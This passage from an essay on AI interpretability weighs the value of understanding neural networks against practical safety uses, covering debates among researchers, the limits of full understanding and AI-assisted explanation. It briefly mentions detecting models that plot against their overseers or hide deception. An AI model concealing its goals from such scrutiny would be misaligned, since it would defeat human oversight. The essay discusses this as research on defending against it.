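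A commenter on the DeepMind post defended curiosity for its results. He was apparently Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. Other commenters call him Richard, and Ngo had signed a very similar objection to Charbel-Raphaël's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He argued that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that people can hardly ever say beforehand how those discoveries will be useful. In his view, Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all before thinking of them, and neither would have got far by considering only plans likely to produce results within ten years.

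If Ngo is right, a funder who cares only about safety should pay some researchers to follow their curiosity without thinking about safety. This is still a practical argument, because it values curiosity for its eventual results. Like LeCun's list of inventions, it also leaves out the failures, such as the years Newton spent on alchemy. Nanda and colleagues concede that Ngo's side may be right about breakthroughs, and they want part of the field to follow its curiosity. But they expect too many researchers to choose such work because they find it the most appealing.

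Another commenter told Ngo that the same curiosity had helped create the dangers of AI. The commenter mentions an early interest in cryptocurrency and regrets that it may have done more harm than good, so this was probably Wei Dai, who designed an early form of digital money. Ngo replied that in the field's first decades researchers were trying to understand thinking, and that progress sped up when they put this aside and aimed for better scores. He admitted that it is easy to fit history to such a theory afterwards.

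Dai's objection is a reason to be careful about what one investigates, and it applies to useful knowledge at least as much as to useless knowledge. It doesn't show that understanding isn't valuable in itself. An explanation of how minds work could have that value and still make people less safe.

### How far away full understanding is

Four days after the announcement, Gao, who had used an autoencoder to describe GPT-4, published the main defence of the old aim of understanding networks fully. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) gives two reasons for pursuing that aim.

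One reason to understand a tool is that its faults become easier to find. A programmer can look for a bug by printing a few values at a time, or by using a debugger to stop the program and inspect everything. Gao says that people who switch to a debugger often discover several false assumptions at once. Similarly, researchers may not be able to tell from a model's behaviour whether it is plotting against them, but they could tell if they understood its internal workings.

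His other reason is that understanding should carry over to future systems. Researchers who know why a safety method works can judge whether it will work on a very different model. A method found by trial and error may stop working without warning, much as a computer problem fixed by changing settings at random may return.

Both reasons are practical, so neither would apply in the equal-performance comparison. Gao and Nanda disagree about how much researchers should try to understand, but both value understanding for its practical uses. Gao thinks full understanding would be so useful that it is worth a large gamble, even though it may be impossible.

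Nanda is more pessimistic. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, he thinks the most ambitious version of the project is "probably dead". A reply beneath Gao's essay gives a possible reason. If full understanding means that one person can answer any question about a model, that person would have to hold all of its detail in mind, and there is far too much. Looking up only the detail relevant to each question would not solve this, because the person would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model undermines the answer, which requires all the detail again. The person could aim only for answers more reliable than those of simpler methods, but this is hardly different from what DeepMind now does. Potts reports that sceptics have a similar doubt. They think faithful explanations grow more complex along with the systems until they are no use to anyone.

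This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to prove that a model contains no deception, since one overlooked part could matter. It matters much less to someone who values understanding for itself, just as physicists can understand lift without following every molecule of air.

Gao points to progress since 2022, when researchers traced one simple behaviour of a language model to more than two dozen of its components, each with 64 channels, or over 1,500 channels in all. His team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and units. But it did so by training new models with few connections, whereas the 2022 researchers explained an ordinary model. Gao also admits that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of an explanation that anyone has devised.

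He hopes researchers might one day produce a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, which had about 117 million parameters (the weights and other numbers set during training). AlgZoo, a collection released in January 2026, contains models with fewer than 1,500 parameters as a challenge for researchers to explain. At 500 numbers to a page, all the parameters of such a model would fit on three pages. GPT-1 is at least 78,000 times as large. The models are in the collection because nobody has explained them, so they may be harder to explain than most models of that size. But they show that people can see every parameter of a very small network and still not understand it.

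### Two kinds of success

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the field should have seen this coming. He says so in a comment that is evidently his, since its writer treats the 2021 paper *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* as his own. He thanks Nanda for changing course openly and says he deliberately left interpretability out of that paper. He thinks the approach dominated for years partly because people were too much in awe of Chris Olah, who did the most to found it.

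Excessive respect for Olah could explain why so many people joined, but it isn't evidence that they were wrong to join. Hendrycks also counts the approach as a failure because it did little for safety. But someone who wanted to know how networks work would credit it with finding the entity-recognition features and discovering that some models add numbers by rotation.

yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), argues that researchers can't keep both kinds of success in view for long. He imagines two scoreboards, one for what people have learnt about a model and one for whether some measure of safety has improved. Researchers who follow DeepMind's advice still take on the extra work of studying a model's insides, but others compare their results with those of simpler methods that skip this work. The projects that survive are the ones that improve the measure, whether or not they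 taught anybody anything.

The example yogesh gives is a method that Anthropic published in May 2026, in which one language model translates the activations of another into ordinary sentences. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody can tell which part of the activations led to a given sentence, and that the translation may describe things that aren't there. He thinks such a method may fail both as an explanation and as a practical tool, because it explains no mechanism and could mislead the people who use it to watch for danger. He wants researchers to commit to one aim or the other.

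The Claude audit suggests that the two aims can sometimes go together, because learning why the score was 0% also made the test useful again. Still, there are signs of the drift he describes. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that DeepMind's wider safety group now focuses more on getting its methods into Google's products. This may well be the right priority for a safety group. But if understanding is valuable in itself, somebody has to track progress in understanding too, and a company with urgent safety problems is unlikely to do that.

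### Leaving the understanding to AI

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes a way around the dispute between Nanda and Gao. People would train an AI assistant to understand another model far better than any person could, then ask it questions about that model. In an early version, one part of the assistant compresses the model's activations into a short list of concepts, and another part has to answer questions using only that list. People can also read the list, and can often check the answers by experiment.

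If the answers were reliable, this would be enough for nearly every practical purpose. People would need some reason to trust the assistant. Durán and Jongsma raised this problem about explaining one opaque program with another. A long record of correct predictions might provide that reason.

It is less clear that the assistant would understand anything. Its training rewards it for predicting what a model will do, and *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* assumes that, with enough data, this training should produce a complete understanding. Vafa's network predicted planetary orbits very accurately, apparently without learning Newton's law, and an assistant could likewise predict a model perfectly without any explanation to give.

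If the assistant does have one, whether that satisfies the principled case depends on what that case requires. Ana, whom the bank refused a loan, needs the true reasons in a form she can follow, and her claim is the same whether a person or a machine found them. Weber's tram suggests the requirement that an explanation should exist and be open to anyone who wants it. That could also be met, and far better than it is for neural networks today.

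But if understanding is valuable because a person's mind comes to reflect how something works, the assistant's understanding doesn't benefit people until they learn from it. Some of its findings might be easy to learn, like addition by rotation, while others might be as hard to follow as Alpöge's proof. People who learnt everything from the assistant would still lose the achievement of working it out themselves, which is the part Pritchard values.

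Bau considers this the most important question in the field, ahead of catching deceptive models and the pure science he was defending. He asks whether people will still know and think about anything once AI can do it for them, and he wants more research on teaching people what AI systems have learnt. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* similarly suggests rewarding the assistant according to how well people perform with its help, but would replace the people with another language model to save time.
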